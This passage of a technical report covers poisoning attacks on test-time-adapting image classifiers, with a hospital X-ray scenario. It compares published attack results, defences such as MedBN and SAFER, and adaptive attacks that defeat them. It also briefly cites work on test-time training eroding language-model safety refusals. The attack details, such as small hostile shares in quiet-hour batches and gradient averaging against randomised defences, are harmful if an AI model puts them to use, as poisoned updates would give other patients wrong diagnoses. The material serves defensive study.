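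The attack needed only a few images because DUA gives its earliest images the most weight. With the settings in this experiment, the first ten images, all submitted by the attacker, supply more than half of the running statistics. Ten images submitted after several hundred ordinary ones would supply only about 5%.

Tent was much harder to damage. When Cong and colleagues fed it 8,000 malicious images in a row, in 40 batches of 200, its accuracy on foggy CIFAR-10 photographs fell by 12.5 percentage points. In a more realistic stream, where each input had a 20% chance of being malicious, its accuracy fell by 2.9 to 11.6 points, depending on the type of image corruption.

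The experiments with test-time training, which updates the model on a practice task, give the clearest evidence of lasting harm. The network processed images one at a time and used group normalisation, which does not mix information between images. Hostile images could therefore affect other users' answers only through the updated parameters. On photographs with heavy glass blur, the frozen model's accuracy was 61.9%, while the updated model's was 30.9% after 50 hostile images and 27.0% after 100.

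Ordinary inputs can repair this kind of damage. When Cong and colleagues gave DUA 500 hostile images followed by 500 ordinary images with glass blur, its accuracy on glass-blurred images recovered to 66.2%, above the frozen model's 58.1%. When the hostile images came last, accuracy was 44.4%. They consider recovery inevitable with their attacks. However, patients whose images arrived before the recovery would still have received wrong answers. If an attack made Tent collapse, the damage might also persist, because nothing in the entropy loss restores a collapsed model.

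### Why the results differ

The main results of the five studies look contradictory until one compares the conditions behind them:

| Study | What the attacker knows about the model | Sees other people's inputs | Hostile share | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Current parameters | Yes | 5% | 93–99% success against a chosen ImageNet-C image |
| Rifat and colleagues | Current parameters | Yes, without correct answers | 20% | Tent's error on CIFAR-10-C rises from 19.7% to 38.0% |
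| Su and colleagues | Original parameters and answers to own inputs | No | 50% | Average error on CIFAR-10-C rises from 18.3% to 36.3% |
| Nguyen and Nguyen | Original parameters | No | 50% | About 90% success on marked images |
| Cong and colleagues | Adaptation method and similar training data | No | 100% during the attack | DUA's accuracy on CIFAR-100 falls from 76.2% to 41.8% |

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from how studies measure success. Wu and colleagues tested two attacks on Tent under the same conditions, with 40 hostile images in a CIFAR-10-C batch. Their targeted attack succeeded 84% of the time, while their attack on everyone's images raised the error rate from 10.5% to 27.0%. Making the model misclassify one chosen image is much easier than making it misclassify most of them. The terms are also confusing, because Su and colleagues use "attack success rate" for the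 ordinary error rate on other users' images, which is about 18% even when nobody attacks.

Access to the current parameters matters more in some attacks than in others. Rifat and colleagues' attack lost about two points on CIFAR-10-C with Tent when it used the original parameters instead of the current ones. For one of Su and colleagues' attacks, the average error rate across Tent, EATA and SAR was 27.7% with the original parameters, 42.0% with the private copy and 45.5% with the live ones. Rifat and colleagues' attack probably relies less on the current parameters because the attacker designs images for a particular batch and can exploit its shared statistics, which depend less on recent updates. Nguyen and Nguyen list that attack as needing no access to other users' data, but the published procedure calculates the attack's effect on the other images in the batch.

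The adaptation method mattered much more in one study than in another because the harm spread by different routes. Wu and colleagues aimed most of their attacks at the batch normalisation statistics, which all six methods they tested recompute. Once 5% of the batch was malicious, the attacks had similar success rates against all six on ImageNet-C. In Su and colleagues' tests, error rates under the stronger attacks ranged from 18% to 74% across methods, which suggests that the harm came mainly through the parameter updates, where the methods differ.

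The type of network also affects how easily an attacker can do harm through recomputed statistics. When only these statistics were updated, Wu and colleagues' attack with 40 hostile images on CIFAR-10-C succeeded 93% of the time on a network with 28 batch normalisation layers and 79% of the time on one with 16. They suspect that more such layers give an attacker more opportunities. Layer normalisation prevents attacks through recomputed statistics, but the experiments on test-time training show that model updates could still carry harm from one user to another.

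Attackers may be able to do more harm than these figures show. Su et al. and Rifat et al. each found that earlier attacks became weak under stricter rules, then found a stronger attack that followed those rules.

### From benchmarks to a hospital

The five studies used public image benchmarks. None attacked a deployed system or reported a real incident, and Nguyen and Nguyen state that they did not target real systems. The experiments therefore show that these attacks can work under certain conditions, but not how often anyone attempts them.

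For a hospital, the risk depends mostly on who can submit images and how large a share of a batch they can supply. If only the hospital's own scanners feed the model, an attacker needs a dishonest employee or a compromised machine. If outside clinics or members of the public can upload images, anyone with an account could try. In a batch of 64, five per cent is about three images and half is 32.

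The number of patients waiting also affects the attacker's share of each batch. If the software closes a batch every minute, a batch might contain 60 X-rays on a busy afternoon and only four on a quiet night. An attacker who submits one image a minute would supply under 2% of the afternoon batch and at least a fifth of the night batch. If the software instead waits for 64 images, a single upload of 32 could make up half of a night-time batch. A hospital that tests its model only on daytime traffic would miss the hours when the model is easiest to attack.

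The attacker's aim determines which patients are at risk and how easily the attack can be detected. Radiologists who check a sample of diagnoses should eventually notice an attack that raises everyone's error rate. An attack aimed at a single patient or a rare marker may affect so few images that a random sample contains none of them. For example, if an attack changes one diagnosis among 10,000 X-rays, a random check of 1,000 has a 10% chance of including it.

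Researchers have also studied whether updates weaken the safety training that makes language models refuse harmful requests. *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Khattar, Rashid and colleagues, 2026) found that updating on a stream that includes harmful requests tends to strengthen the model's existing response to them, which was usually refusal but sometimes compliance. *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails* (Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) found that test-time training can make a model more likely to comply with harmful requests, although the models in this study discard the update after each answer, so it does not carry over to other users.

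## Hardening the update against malicious inputs

An operator can protect an adapting model by changing how it computes batch statistics, which source model it starts from, how it processes incoming images, how it updates, or whose inputs it combines. Most published defences reduce the damage in experiments, but the results depend heavily on whether the attacker knew about the defence.

### Replacing the mean with the median

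The smallest change comes from Park, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *MedBN*. Each batch normalisation layer centres the activations x on their median η instead of their mean, and measures their spread ρ around that median:

$$\eta = \text{median}(x_1,\dots,x_n), \qquad \rho^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\eta)^2$$

In the earlier four-image example, with activations of 1, 2, 3 and a hostile 12, the median is 2.5, so the third patient's value stays above the centre. (The formula in *MedBN* takes the upper of the two middle values, but this makes little difference in a real layer with thousands of activations.)

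The spread is still an average, though, so the hostile image raises it from 0.71 to 4.82. This shrinks the third patient's output from +1.41 before the attack to +0.10, which still has the correct sign, unlike the −0.34 that ordinary batch normalisation gives.

Park and colleagues also tried using a median for the spread. This protected better against targeted attacks but raised the error rate on unattacked ImageNet-C images from 66.6% to 85.1%, so they kept the average. MedBN's error rate on those images was 69.6%.

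They tested MedBN with the insider's targeted attack by Wu and colleagues, and let the attacker know which defence was in use. The table shows how often the attack succeeded in batches of 200, when the model recomputed its statistics but took no gradient steps:

| Statistics | CIFAR-10-C, 20% hostile | CIFAR-100-C, 20% hostile | ImageNet-C, 10% hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch mean | 83.9% | 91.8% | 97.8% |
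| Batch median (MedBN) | 19.2% | 2.8% | 0.4% |
| Blend of batch and training statistics | 33.9% | 16.6% | 32.2% |
| Blend, using the batch median | 8.8% | 2.0% | 1.1% |

Without an attack, MedBN raised the error rate by 0.3 points on CIFAR-10-C, 0.7 on CIFAR-100-C and 2.9 on ImageNet-C. It was less effective against an attack on the whole batch, which raised the error rate on CIFAR-10-C from 14.9% to 31.0% with the mean and from 15.2% to 22.3% with MedBN's median.

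Park and colleagues prove that hostile values cannot push the median outside the range of the ordinary values if less than half of the batch is hostile, but that range can be wide. Suppose the ordinary activations follow a bell curve and the attacker places every hostile value on the same side. A hostile share of 5% then moves the median by 0.07 standard deviations, 20% by 0.32, and 40% by 0.97. The attacker can also combine small shifts in many layers. In the CIFAR-10-C experiments, the targeted attack on MedBN succeeded 7% of the time with a 5% hostile share and 38% with a 40% share.

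When 20% of the images in every CIFAR-10-C batch were malicious, Tent's error rate was 25.8% with MedBN and 35.7% without it. MedBN does not help models without batch normalisation, and it does not limit the gradient step.

### Keeping some of the training statistics

An attacker who submits test images cannot alter the training statistics. Wu and colleagues therefore blend the training statistics with the batch statistics, as Schneider and colleagues did for small batches, and give the training statistics a fixed weight τ. With τ = 0.6, the hostile image in the four-image example moves the mean by 1 instead of 2.5. Unlike the median, the blend does not limit this movement, so an attacker who can produce extreme enough activations can cancel the protection. On ImageNet-C, accuracy on ordinary images started to fall only when τ exceeded 0.6.

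Wu and colleagues also found that their attack disturbed the statistics most in the later layers, so they used only training statistics there. Doing this in the last 16 batch normalisation layers lowered accuracy by about two percentage points. On ImageNet-C, an attack with 20 hostile images had a 100% success rate. Combining the blend with training statistics in the later layers roughly halved that rate, with a negligible loss of accuracy. They warn that an attacker who supplies more images may still succeed.

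### Starting from an adversarially trained model

In adversarial training, developers alter training images to fool the model and teach it to classify them correctly. Wu and colleagues expected a model trained this way to tolerate disturbed batch statistics, because the altered images also disturb the statistics during training. With eight hostile images in a batch of 200, adversarial training cut the attack's success on ImageNet-C by about 80%. With 32, the attack still succeeded more than 70% of the time. Adding the blend with τ = 0.6 reduced the attack's success rate with 20 hostile images to about 20%.

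Adversarial training can greatly reduce accuracy on unaltered images. Koziak and Guo (2026), in *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation*, compared two frozen models on PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. They trained the models on three kinds of picture and tested them on the fourth. On unaltered images, the conventional model averaged 80.1% accuracy and the adversarially trained one 58.1%. When an attacker altered every test image, the conventional model's accuracy fell to 37.6% and the adversarially trained model's to 57.8%.

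A hospital would normally need its vendor to provide an adversarially trained model, because the training requires labelled data. The hospital should compare the new model's accuracy on ordinary X-rays with the old model's before considering how well the new one resists attack.

### Filtering images and combining altered copies

Many attacks hide fine patterns in an image's pixels. JPEG compression, blurring and low-pass filtering reduce fine detail, so they can weaken those patterns before the model adapts.

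Koziak and Guo's own defence, SAFER, combines several altered versions of each image:

1. The software makes four copies of each image, applying up to three random changes to each copy. At least one change must blur the image or filter out fine detail.
2. The model computes internal features for the original and the copies. The software then measures how strongly each version's features correlate with those of the other versions, averaged over the batch.
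3. The software drops the version with the lowest correlation and weights the rest in proportion to theirs. If the original scores 0.1 and the copies score 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, the original gets no weight and the copies get 0.19, 0.23, 0.27 and 0.31.
4. The model's answer is the weighted average of the remaining predictions, and Tent minimises the entropy of that average.

Koziak and Guo created the hostile images on a separate model and limited each pixel change to 8 of the 255 brightness steps. These are the average accuracies on PACS:

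| Defence added to Tent | No attack | Half of images attacked | All images attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.4% | 53.1% | 27.8% |
| Blur | 85.1% | 58.5% | 37.6% |
| Low-pass filter | 83.6% | 73.2% | 65.9% |
| JPEG compression | 84.6% | 80.1% | 75.8% |
| SAFER | 84.6% | 80.8% | 79.8% |

JPEG compression performed almost as well as SAFER with much less computation, since SAFER processes five versions of every image. SAFER also loses more accuracy on some other data. On OfficeHome's artistic images of everyday objects, it lowered Tent's accuracy from 56.4% to 51.2% when there was no attack. A variant that gives more weight to the original image kept 54.7%, but scored only 19.9% when every image was malicious, compared with 40.3% for standard SAFER.

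We can learn little from these results about protecting other patients, because the accuracies include the attacked images. If the attack had affected only the predictions for those images, Tent's accuracy with half of the images attacked would have been about 56.6%, halfway between 85.4% and 27.8%. It was actually 53.1%, so harm to other images probably explains only a few points of the drop.

SAFER also uses one set of weights for the whole batch. If three of 64 X-rays are malicious, the other 61 originals still correlate well with their copies, so the software may keep the originals, including the malicious ones. Sharing weights gives each user's images another way to affect other people's results.

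### Screening and slowing the updates

Su and colleagues measured harm to other users directly, again with an attacker who sees only their own images. They started with plain entropy minimisation on CIFAR-10-C and added defences one at a time. One attack used images that left the model uncertain, and the other used images that made it confident in a wrong answer so that they would pass an entropy filter.

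| Defences, added cumulatively | Error rate, uncertain hostile images | Error rate, confident hostile images |
|---|---|---|
| None (Tent) | 73.9% | 54.1% |
| Skip high-entropy images | 35.9% | 46.2% |
| Require consistent answers on altered copies | 20.1% | 24.0% |
| Guide updates with a slowly changing average model | 19.8% | 20.2% |

Tent's error rate was 19.7% without an attack, so the three defences together removed almost all of the added errors. The slow average resembles those in CoTTA and ROID and keeps 99.9% of its old value at each update. Randomly restoring 1% of the parameters to their source values helped when Su and colleagues used it alone, but not when they added it to the other three defences.

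The entropy filter did little against confident hostile images, and Park and colleagues found the same weakness using Wu and colleagues' attack. Hostile images made up 20% of Park and colleagues' batches before filtering and at least 15% of the images that passed. These images tended to have small gradients, so methods that guard against large gradients may miss them. Clipping each image's gradient, as DP-Tent does for privacy, limits the effect of one image on the parameters but not the combined effect of many.

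### Separating users

Adapting to one image at a time and then resetting isolates users from one another completely. Wu and colleagues excluded single-image methods from their attack experiments for this reason, and noted that these methods usually perform worse than batch-based ones. They can also be slow, as with the episodic vision-language methods described earlier, which make 63 altered copies of every image.

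Giving each user a separate copy of the adaptable parameters lets the model learn from more than one image, though more slowly than a shared model would. The vision transformer in the privacy experiments has 38,400 adaptable parameters, which take up about 150 kilobytes, so 10,000 copies would need about 1.5 gigabytes. The extra computation is a larger burden than the storage, because the software can no longer process everyone's images with the same parameters.

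Separate copies of a model protect users only until the copies are combined. In a federated system, many devices or organisations train their own copies, and a server combines the results. *FedPoisonTTP* (2025) presents a poisoning attack on test-time personalisation in such systems. If a vendor merges copies adapted at different hospitals, hostile inputs at one hospital could affect the model used by the others.

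A simpler defence for a hospital that accepts outside uploads is to update the model and compute batch statistics using only images from its own scanners, then classify the outside images with the resulting model. Outside users then cannot change the model, although a dishonest employee still could. The model may also adapt poorly to outside clinics whose scanners produce different images.

### Attackers who know the defence

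A defence can defeat an existing attack without removing the weakness behind it. Most of the attacks described here improve a hostile image step by step, using a gradient to find the most harmful change. If the defence makes random changes to each image, the gradient from one step may not help with the next, and the search can fail even though harmful images exist. An attacker who knows about the defence can average the gradient over many random changes.

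Koziak and Guo attacked SAFER on the paintings in PACS, altering every image. Hostile images prepared on a separate model left SAFER with 73% accuracy. An attacker who had the defended model and used one random sample per step cut accuracy to between 13% and 18%. With eight samples per step, accuracy fell to 6–7%, not far above the 1–2% for Tent without a defence. This attacker had access to the deployed model and also knew about the defence, so the result does not show what an outsider who only knew about SAFER could achieve.

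Testing with a stronger attack does not replace testing with one that uses knowledge of the target model. When Koziak and Guo switched from their usual attack to AutoAttack, a standard set of stronger attacks, but still prepared the images on a separate model, SAFER's accuracy stayed at 73%.

MedBN has better evidence behind it, because the attacker in its main tests knew about the median. Park and colleagues also tried an "adaptive" attack that kept the median of the hostile images close to that of the ordinary ones. Against Tent with MedBN, it succeeded 7% of the time, compared with 18% for the original attack. The constraint hindered the attacker, so this test reveals little about what a better-designed attack could do. Even the original attack may understate the risk, because a small change to an activation affects the median only if that activation is the middle value, and the gradient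 therefore gives little guidance on how to move the median.

| Defence | Tested against an attack that took it into account? |
|---|---|
| MedBN | Yes |
| Blended statistics | Yes, by Park and colleagues |
| Adversarially trained source model | Yes, the attacker had its parameters |
| JPEG compression, blur and low-pass filter | No |
| SAFER | Yes, and its protection almost disappeared |
| Entropy filter | Yes, with confident hostile images |
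| Consistency across copies and slow averaging | No attack aimed specifically at them |

### A minimal security test

A hospital should test the complete system it plans to deploy, with the same batch size, reset schedule and defences. The test should include at least the following:

- The hostile share should match the most that one account could supply at the quietest hour. The tester should also try larger shares to find where the defence fails.
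- One simulated attacker should know only the original model and the answers to their own inputs. Another should know the current parameters, the rest of the batch and the defence.
- The attacks should try to raise everyone's error rate, change one chosen patient's diagnosis, and make the model misread only images with a particular mark. Nguyen and Nguyen showed that the last kind can create a hidden weakness in a model that was clean when its developers released it, so inspecting the source model is not enough.
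- If the model updates its parameters, the attacks should include both uncertain and confident hostile images.
- The tester should count errors only on other patients' images, both during the attack and after it stops. Errors that continue afterwards show that the hospital needs a way to restore an earlier version.

The tester should run the frozen model and an unattacked adapting model on the same images. If the attacked model makes more errors on other patients' images than the frozen model does, a successful attack would leave those patients worse off than if the hospital had not adapted the model.

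Targeted attacks need a separate limit, because one changed diagnosis barely affects the average. If 300 independent attempts all fail, the hospital can be 95% confident that this attack succeeds less than about 1% of the time. Another attack could succeed more often, so the hospital should repeat the test when researchers publish a stronger attack, and whenever the hospital changes the model or who can submit images.

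## How protecting one property affects the others

Clipping, filtering and separate copies affect how much one patient's image can change the model. A privacy measure can therefore change which groups benefit from adaptation, and a defence against poisoning can discard images from the patients for whom the model already works worst. Most of the evidence on these interactions comes from ordinary training, where developers fit a model to labelled records. Some comes from adapting models, and the rest is inferred from how the methods work.

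### Privacy protection can cost some groups more

Differentially private training clips each record's gradient and adds noise, as DP-Tent does. *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2019) found that this reduced accuracy most for small groups. In a gender classifier trained on 29,500 lighter-skinned faces and 500 darker-skinned ones, private training reduced accuracy more on the darker-skinned faces.

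They traced the cause by training models on handwritten digits, with the number of 8s in the training data cut from 5,851 to 500. An ordinarily trained model classified 97% of the 8s correctly. Clipping or noise alone lowered this to 93%, and the two together lowered it to 77%. Accuracy on the digit 2, which was still common, fell only from 99% to 98%.

A batch of 256 digits contained only two or three 8s. The model had learned less about the 8s, so their gradients were longer, averaging 12 at the start of ordinary training compared with less than 3 for common digits. Without clipping, these gradients would have been stronger than the noise, but clipping shortened them to a length of 1, which made them about as weak as the noise, and the model never finished learning the 8s.

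This effect was measured in ordinary training and may not carry over fully to test-time adaptation (TTA). In ordinary training, a large gradient usually means that the model is wrong about a labelled record. Entropy minimisation uses no labels, and in the two-class model its gradient is largest when the model is about 82% confident. Clipping could even help a small group. In the earlier two-group example, the 60 confident patients push the shared offset up with a total force of 11.8, and the other 40 push it down with 1.2. Clipping each patient's gradient to 0.02 reduces these forces to 1.2 and 0.8. The drift slows, but every patient in group B still ends up misdiagnosed.

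The effect of noise is easier to predict. If the software uses a clipping limit of 0.2, batches of 100 and the noise level that gives ε = 1, the noise alone moves the offset by a typical distance of 0.17 over 100 updates. That would flip the answer about 12% of the time for a patient with a logit of −0.2, and almost never for a patient with a logit of −1. Groups whose correct answers lie close to the decision boundary would therefore suffer most of the errors the noise causes. The ImageNet-C images that Li and colleagues used carry no demographic labels, so their results cannot confirm this for people.

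Studies of real patients have found smaller disparities than the digit experiment. Tayebi Arasteh, Ziller and colleagues (2024), in *Preserving fairness and diagnostic accuracy in private large-scale AI models*, trained a classifier on 153,502 chest X-rays and tested it on 39,809 more. These are areas under the ROC curve (AUC) for the youngest and oldest patients:

| Training | Under 30 | 80 and over | Gap |
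|---|---|---|---|
| Not private | 91.6% | 88.2% | 3.5 points |
| ε = 7.89 | 89.7% | 85.5% | 4.2 points |
| ε = 0.29 | 86.5% | 81.3% | 5.2 points |

They conclude that privacy largely did not amplify discrimination, judging mainly by differences in accuracy, but the age gap in AUC did widen somewhat. Difficulty fits this result better than group size, which cannot explain why patients under 30 lost less performance than the oldest patients despite supplying fewer than 3% of the training images. Older patients' X-rays are often harder to read, and the diagnoses on which the ordinary model did worst tended to lose the most under privacy. The loss for a diagnosis had almost no correlation with its number of examples.

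The same team also trained a model to detect pancreatic cancer on a much smaller set of 1,625 CT scans. At ε = 0.29, accuracy for the youngest quarter of patients was 9.0 points higher than for other patients, and accuracy for the third-youngest quarter was 9.5 points lower. Without privacy protection, no age group differed by more than two points. Each quarter had fewer than 90 test scans, so the exact figures are uncertain.

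*Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification* (Berrada, De and colleagues, 2023) compared private and ordinary models on another set of chest X-rays, across subgroups defined by combinations of age, sex and race. At ε = 8, the private model's disparities were not systematically worse than the ordinary model's. The researchers suggest that private training does not inherently cause the large disparities found in earlier work. Their method started from a model pre-trained on 14 million public images and used very large batches, which reduce the effect of the noise added for privacy. A hospital's adapting model also starts out trained, but it may see only 64 images per batch.

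Medical evidence on how privacy protection affects fairness is still limited. The review *Differential privacy for medical deep learning* (2025) covered 74 studies, only five of which examined fairness. Outside medical imaging, *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (Suleymanov, Novruzova et al., 2026) found that privacy protection left some subgroups with acceptable accuracy, while accuracy for others, often under-represented ones, fell almost to chance.

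The hospital can measure how much accuracy each group loses to the noise by running the clipped model with and without it and subtracting the group's two accuracies. *Disparate Impact in Differential Privacy from Gradient Misalignment* (2022) defines fairness as an equal loss of accuracy across groups when privacy is added. One test at a single ε is not enough, because *Privacy at a Price* (2024) found that the effect of privacy on fairness does not consistently rise or fall as the noise changes.

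### Checking fairness requires sensitive information

A hospital cannot compare a model's error rates by ethnicity without knowing patients' ethnicity, and privacy rules often restrict the collection and use of such data. No update rule removes this conflict, because a gap between groups is defined by who belongs to each group. The hospital can limit the conflict by recording ethnicity only for an audit sample, storing it apart from the diagnoses, and deleting it after calculating the error rates.

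By comparison, publishing the results sacrifices little privacy. Suppose the hospital reports the error rate for a group of 100 patients. Replacing one patient changes the rate by at most one percentage point, so adding Laplace noise, the standard choice for a single number, with a standard deviation of 1.4 points is enough for ε = 1. If the error rate is about 10%, the estimate already has a standard error of 3 points due to chance, and the added noise raises it only to 3.3. For 900 patients, the added noise would be 0.16 points. Smaller groups need more noise, and each repeated report on the same patients weakens their privacy further.

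### Fairness methods can change who is exposed

Making a model fairer can also change whose data an attacker can detect in its training set. In *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Fairness*, Chang and Shokri (2020) attacked models trained with and without fairness constraints, most of them decision trees. The constraints raised the risk of membership inference for disadvantaged groups. The *Holistic Survey of Privacy and Fairness in Machine Learning* (2023) attributes this to fair models memorising more of the data from those groups. A model with few examples of a group may be able to reach the required accuracy only by fitting each one individually.

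Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Fairness Interventions Come at the Cost of Privacy*, got a different result with neural networks that classify faces. Existing attacks worked less well on the fair models, because fairness training made the models less confident about most of the training images. But an attacker who could query both the original and the fair model did better than before, because fairness training had shifted predictions for training images differently from predictions for new ones. A hospital that keeps a frozen model for comparison should therefore not let outsiders query both it and the corrected model.

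Suleymanov and colleagues tested five fairness methods and found no uniform effect on privacy. The effect depended on the type of model, the size of the group and the method. All three studies concern ordinary training.

Making a model more accurate for a badly served group does not necessarily reduce that group's exposure to privacy attacks. In *Spurious Privacy Leakage in Neural Networks*, Zhang, Pang and Mauw (2025) tested an attack that tries to identify which images a model was trained on, using models trained on Waterbirds. When the attack wrongly flagged about 3% of images outside the training set, it found 31% of the training images in the most exposed group and 3% in a group where the background was a reliable cue. Training that targets the worst group's error improved accuracy for the most exposed group, but the attack still found 31% of its images. The model had memorised the unusual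 images at least as much as it did without that training.

DeYO and DualTTA also raise worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, but they do so by changing the model during use. Their updates may expose the worst group more, though this is an inference. An unusual image probably produces an update that few other images would, which would make the image easier to detect.

The hospital can check this by adding artificial X-rays to its test and feeding half of them to the model. For each group, it averages the share of fed-in images that the attack identifies and the share of withheld images that the attack correctly rules out. Suleymanov and colleagues treat this average as the group's privacy risk and measure disparity as the difference between the highest and lowest group risks. With 100 images per group, the standard error of each group's risk is about five percentage points, so the test would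 detect only large disparities.

### A privacy guarantee gives limited protection against poisoning

Differential privacy limits how much one image can change the model, whether the image comes from a patient or an attacker. It should therefore weaken some poisoning attacks. In the earlier example, six hostile images in each batch of 64 raised the shared offset by about 1.05 over 50 batches. Clipping each image's contribution to 0.05 would cut the increase to 0.23. But if the operator raises the learning rate to make up for the smaller steps, the protection shrinks.

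The formal guarantee weakens quickly as the number of hostile images grows. Suppose that, without an attack, the random noise in DP-Tent gives a particular patient a wrong diagnosis with probability P. If an attacker then replaces k ordinary images in one earlier batch, the probability is at most

$$P_{\text{attack}} \le \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(P) + k\mu\big), \qquad \mu = \frac{2}{\sigma}$$

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ reverses it. If the attacker repeats this in m batches, √m·kμ replaces kμ. Starting from a 5% chance of error, the limits are:

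| Hostile images | Highest possible error at ε = 1 | Highest possible error at ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 58% |
| 3 in one batch | 17% | over 99% |
| 6 in one batch | 40% | over 99% |
| 6 in each of 50 batches | over 99% | over 99% |

These are calculated upper bounds, and a real attack may do much less harm. But a hospital cannot present ε = 10 as a defence against poisoning, and even ε = 1 gives no guarantee against an account that keeps submitting images.

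Protecting privacy can also interfere with other defences. Li and colleagues removed the entropy filters from their main private methods, although such a filter halved Tent's error rate under one of the attacks by Su and colleagues. MedBN is incompatible with the privacy guarantee because its median depends on every image in the batch, as the statistics in ordinary batch normalisation do. A slowly changing average of the private parameters is compatible because it uses no patient data directly.

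Adversarial training raises a different privacy question, because it affects the people in the original training data. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Song and colleagues that found more membership leakage in adversarially trained models, and a later study that used a better evaluation and contradicted that finding. A hospital that receives such a model should ask the vendor for a membership test instead of assuming either result. Fairness training may also make models less secure. Tian and colleagues cite earlier research in which fair models were more vulnerable to adversarial inputs than biased ones.

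### Security filters can discard the patients who need help

A filter that skips uncertain images removes some hostile ones, but a model is often uncertain about the patients it serves worst. In the two-group example, a filter that accepts only predictions with an entropy below 0.6 would reject all ten patients in group B and the 30 in group A whose predictions are uncertain. The model would then update only on the remaining 60 patients, and every diagnosis in group B would still become wrong at the second update.

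Tests on adapting models give mixed evidence on whether filtering by entropy lowers worst-group accuracy. In the Waterbirds comparison by Nguyen and colleagues, SAR and EATA, which both filter by entropy, had slightly lower worst-group accuracy than Tent, but both did better than Tent on coloured digits. The methods also differ in other ways, so these results do not isolate the effect of the filter.

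Clipping can limit the influence of extreme images without discarding them. When Li and colleagues added an entropy filter to Tent, the best setting rejected 40% of the images and reached 62.9% accuracy on ImageNet-C, while clipping kept every image and reached 64.9%. A model can therefore be accurate without the filter, but this result does not show that clipping stops an attacker as well as the filter does. A hospital that needs a filter should record how often it rejects images from each group, which requires knowing patients' groups but not their diagnoses. A high rejection rate for one group is a reason to have radiologists review more of its X-rays.

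### Choosing a design for the hospital

The hospital has four main options for its X-ray classifier. It can freeze the model, share one model that is reset after every batch, give each site its own continually adapting copy, or share one continually adapting model among all sites. In the table, "TTA" marks effects measured on adapting models, "ordinary" marks effects measured on models that do not adapt at test time, and "inferred" marks effects that follow from the design or from related results.

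| Design | Accuracy under shift | Group gaps | Leakage about new patients | Poisoning of other patients' results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | TTA: 55.0% on ImageNet-C, with no recovery | Ordinary: 4.5 and 14.5 points less accurate for groups left out of training in two TableShift tasks | Inferred: none through the parameters, which never change | Inferred: none, since inputs do not interact |
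| Shared, reset after every batch | TTA: recomputed batch statistics added 12.2 points on CIFAR-10-C | TTA, very limited: six speakers all gained when the model reset after each utterance | Inferred: only through results in the same batch | TTA: up to 100% success against a chosen image, but the harm ends with the batch |
| One continual copy per site | Inferred: suits the local scanner but learns from fewer images | Inferred: a local minority can still lose out | Inferred: limited to people who can use or inspect that copy | Inferred: limited to the site, where an attacker may supply a larger share |
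| Shared and continual | TTA: 60.8% on ImageNet-C, with a risk of collapse on long streams | TTA, on birds: Tent lowered worst-group accuracy by 7.9 points | Inferred from attacks on retrained models | TTA: Tent's error on other users' images rose from 19.7% to 73.9% |

The figures come from different datasets and cannot rank the designs. The hospital has to run its own comparison. Suppose it labels 1,000 X-rays from the new scanner, including 200 from patients over 75, and finds the following:

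| Design | All patients | Patients over 75 |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 78% | 74% |
| Shared, reset after every batch | 86% | 80% |
| One continual copy per site | 88% | 82% |
| Shared and continual | 89% | 71% |

The frozen model is by design less exposed to leakage and poisoning, so an adapting model is worth using only if it is more accurate. The shared continual model has the best average accuracy, but it does worse than the frozen model for older patients. That difference is only six patients out of 200 and could be chance. Even so, the shared model is the most exposed to leakage and poisoning, and its one-point gain over separate copies is not worth that risk to the hospital.

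The choice between the other two adapting designs depends on who has access to the model. Separate copies for each site gain ten points, two more than resetting after every batch, but they keep traces of patients' images from batch to batch. At a site that adapts on batches of 16, three hostile images make up 19% of the batch, compared with 5% of a batch of 64. Resetting after every batch removes the lasting traces, and the hospital can keep outside uploads out of the batch statistics, so this is the more cautious choice when outside users have access. If only hospital staff can use the model, separate copies with clipping and scheduled resets would also be reasonable. If the frozen model had scored 85%, the hospital would have little reason to adapt.

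### When a trade-off is real

An apparent trade-off between privacy and accuracy may only reflect a poor starting method. In tests by Li and colleagues, clipping, a necessary step for privacy, raised Tent's accuracy by 4.1 points in continual use and by 5.0 points with resets between corruption types. Only the noise added to complete the privacy guarantee lowered accuracy.

Part of that loss is unavoidable, because the guarantee applies equally to images from attackers and images from patients with rare conditions. Suppose three patients with an unusual form of pneumonia arrive in separate batches, and without them the model would diagnose the next such patient correctly half the time. At ε = 1, the formula that limits poisoning also limits how much their images can help, so the chance of a correct diagnosis can rise to at most 66%. Any method with the same guarantee has this limit. With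 hundreds of such patients the limit hardly matters, so the conflict is greatest for the smallest groups.

To tell the two cases apart, the hospital should tune the existing method as carefully as the new one and compare them at the same privacy level. Li and colleagues did part of this by retuning the learning rate for every component they added to Tent. The comparison should also account for what the better method requires. *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) adjusts clipping for each group so that privacy no longer reduces accuracy more for some groups than for others. To use that approach on a live stream, the hospital would need to know the group of every patient whose image updates the model.

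## Watching a model that keeps changing, and undoing its updates

If a hospital tests its X-ray classifier in March and then lets it adapt, it is using a different classifier by June. The March test measured the source model, or one run of updates on one stream of images. A frozen model loses accuracy only when its inputs or the right answers change, but an adapting model can also lose accuracy through its own updates.

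Entropy minimisation raises a model's average confidence whether or not its answers improve, so average confidence is an unreliable alarm, even though it needs no labels. In the earlier example of 100 X-rays, a monitor that estimated the error rate as one minus the average confidence would show errors falling from 40% to 10%, although 40 diagnoses stayed wrong throughout. A fixed correction would not solve this, because the relation between confidence and accuracy can change. When Nam and colleagues ran a frozen model through 15 types of corruption, that relation changed markedly, even though the calibration error was about 20% on both the first and the last 1,000 images.

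### Why repeated tests raise false alarms

Labels give a more direct check, but checking again and again creates a statistical problem. Suppose radiologists label a fresh sample every week, and the hospital applies an ordinary test with a 5% chance of a false alarm. If accuracy never changes, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is

$$1 - 0.95^{52} \approx 0.93$$

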